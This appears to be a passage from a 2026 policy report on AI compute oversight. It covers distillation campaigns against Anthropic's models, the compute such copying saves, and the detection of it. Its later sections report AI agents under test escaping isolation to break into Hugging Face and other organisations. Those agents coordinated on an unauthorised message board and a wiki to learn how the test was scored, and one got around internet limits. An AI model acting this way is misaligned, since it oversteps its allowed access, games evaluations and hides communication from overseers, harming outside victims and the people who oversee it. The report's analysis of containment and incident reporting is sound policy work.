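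Anthropic made the most detailed accusation of early 2026. In February, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to three Chinese companies: over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The exchanges went through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reported much larger numbers.

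| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Z.ai | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The rows cover different periods, so they aren't directly comparable. It is also unclear how much of the increase since February comes from more copying and how much from better detection.

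The US government took up the accusation in April, when a White House memo described "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by mostly China-based actors (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). In September, the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint warning (Defense One, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). On 30 September, OpenAI separately accused Moonshot of distilling models (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

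Anthropic bases its February accusations on network addresses, payment methods, information attached to the requests, and reports from other companies that saw the same behaviour. It says it traced some DeepSeek accounts to individual researchers, and that the timing of MiniMax's activity matched its public product plans. The evidence is fairly specific, but outsiders would need the account records to check it, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses.

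Later claims that DeepSeek and Moonshot copied OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra are less well supported. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that the claims rest largely on anonymous sources and that Moonshot has previously denied developing its models this way.

China's commerce ministry called the September allegations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, complains that the American warning gave no evidence. The ministry also made two arguments that do not dispute the facts. It defended distillation as a normal technique, and it accused Washington of double standards because American companies have trained on the output of Chinese models.

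Reuters provides some evidence from outside the American companies. It reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, corporate disclosures and other documents, and found researchers openly describing how they used OpenAI's models to make training data. The documents confirm that the practice is common in China, but not the fake accounts or the numbers in Anthropic's table.

### How much computing imitation saves

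Nobody has measured how much developers save by training on copied data. CNAS explains that a proper test would train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, which would require private data from several companies and training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models doesn't reveal the saving either. Chinese models do relatively well on science and programming, which may be easy to copy, but their developers may have focused on those skills because they are useful.

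The amount of text involved is easier to estimate. CNAS cites an estimate by Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's first report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. Suppose that one company had the upper figure and trained a model like R1 on all of it:

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 parameters × 4 × 10^11 tokens ≈ 9 × 10^22 FLOP

Training on the copied answers would take about 2 per cent of R1's total compute, and 750 H100s could do it in under five days. Anthropic argues that export controls limit large-scale distillation because it still requires advanced chips, but by this calculation the training step needs only a modest number. A company would still need a good base model, which takes a large training run to make.

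Producing the answers doesn't take much computing either. If the copied model used 100 billion parameters per token, generating 400 billion tokens would take about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of a 10^26 run. The larger saving probably comes from avoiding failed experiments, because the follower can learn from the answers what works. Followers should therefore be able to spend less on experiments and more on final training runs. Epoch AI looked for this pattern in the accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai, and only MiniMax fits it.

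*Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) cites Alibaba's report on its Qwen3 models, in which distillation took about a tenth of the GPU hours of reinforcement learning for one stage of training and gave better results. But Alibaba was copying its own larger models and could see the probabilities they gave to each possible next token. A company copying a competitor's model usually sees only the finished text, so it may save less computing time.

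Kimi K2.5 came close to GPT-5's general score five months after GPT-5's release, with about an eleventh of the estimated training compute. If algorithmic progress halves the compute needed every eight months, five months of it would explain a factor of about 1.5. The remaining factor of roughly seven would come from everything else, including better data, efficient design, tuning to public tests and perhaps imitation.

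An American official told Reuters that imitation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts that losing access would be only a temporary setback, mostly for smaller companies. Even the White House acknowledged in its memo that copying doesn't reproduce a model's full capabilities, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

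A distilled model can be weaker than the original and still be more dangerous. Anthropic reports from its own research that such a model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, and that the original's safeguards don't carry over. This is again a company's finding about a practice it wants to stop, but it deserves independent testing because it implies that a provider can't prevent such copying just by blocking questions about weapons.

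The companies that sell access to a model are in the best position to notice imitation. They can look for thousands of accounts asking similar questions, although a copier can spread its requests among several cloud companies. CNAS points out that Amazon promises customers not to share their inputs or the model's outputs with the model's developer. A licence could require the cloud company to monitor for imitation itself. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences cut the data distillers collected by 90 to 99 per cent, so such a duty might be quite effective.

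### Break-ins from inside registered sites

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model with software that lets it take actions, such as running programs, without a person approving each step. The agents were being tested on their hacking skills and were supposed to be isolated. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

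METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated and reported on 26 August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents also used a German wiki as a message board, and that OpenAI didn't disclose this for weeks.

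On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that malicious software from one model ran on 15 systems.

No weights had to leave either company, and the work needed few chips compared with a frontier cluster. If one copy of a model on 16 H100s can serve 50 agents at a time, 1,200 agents need 24 copies, or 384 chips. That is far fewer than the 5,000 chips an operator could hide in the earlier inspection example.

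These incidents resemble a laboratory release, though the rules for reporting them are quite different.

| Rules | What must be reported | To whom | How fast | Who can order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSAP | Exposure of a worker, or escape past the containment barriers | CDC or APHIS | Immediately, with a form within seven days | CDC or APHIS |
| California's SB 53 | Listed critical incidents, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone | The state's Office of Emergency Services | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury looks imminent | Nobody under this law, though the state can seek fines |
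| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | The European Commission's AI Office | Without undue delay | The Commission, which can restrict or withdraw a model |

A break-in that injures nobody may fall outside California's list, depending on how officials read its clause on models that deceive their developers. FSAP requires laboratories to report even harmless releases, which lets officials look for weak procedures before somebody gets hurt. An AI rule should similarly cover any unauthorised access to an outside system, even if the damage is slight.

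A deadline that starts when the developer discovers the problem can also start too late. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. A register could help if it listed each site's network addresses and a person to call at any hour. The victim could then ask the authority where the traffic came from, although an agent that goes through someone else's computer would be harder to trace.

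OpenAI itself decided when to pause training. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training, and in September, after another agent got around limits on its internet access, it announced a wider one. The export controls that the US government used against Anthropic in June would be poorly suited to a test that American staff run in the United States.

Once OpenAI shuts down its agents, they can't keep spreading as an infection might, unless they have copied themselves elsewhere. But shutting them down doesn't return stolen data or remove malicious software from other people's machines.

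A licence could do more about network access than about small hardware or imitation, because the operator and the building are already on the register. Inspectors test a BSL-4 laboratory's filters and seals before anyone works there, and a licence could similarly require an independent team to check that a test environment is cut off from the internet and that any outgoing traffic is recorded where the agents can't alter it. This would suit dangerous tests much better than everyday use, because agents with useful jobs often need the internet.

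### How many months of warning?

Supporters of compute oversight can reply that these risks matter only once somebody has trained a capable model, and that the most capable models still come first from large clusters. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If governments watch the few leading companies, they should see a dangerous ability before it spreads.

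The reply is right about the order of events, but open-weight models have recently been four to seven months behind closed ones with or without a register. An authority can add earlier knowledge. If a developer tested a new model and used it internally for two months before release, an authority that saw the test results at the start would have six to nine months before an open-weight model caught up. It would know about the training run even earlier, but not yet what the model could do.

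That gives defenders two more months for repairs than they would have after release, but even nine months is too short to design a new agency. Blacklisting one company, Megaspeed, took about 18 months. The warning is therefore much more useful to an authority that already has staff and legal powers.

Imitation can start the day a model goes on sale. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. But Anthropic reports no attempts to imitate Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public couldn't use. Restricting access at first may therefore delay imitation as well as public use of the model itself, and early test results would help an authority decide which models justify the restriction.

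The register may also miss a developer that catches up with the first. Six months of algorithmic progress at the earlier rate would reduce a 10^26 run to about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, which 25,000 H100s could finish in 90 days. With an eleven-fold saving like Kimi K2.5's, fewer than 4,000 would be enough. Both clusters would be smaller than the 43,000 chips at which a register would catch a 10^26 run of the same length, and the second developer may be in another country. An authority that learns of a new ability from the first cluster should plan as if others will have it within the year.
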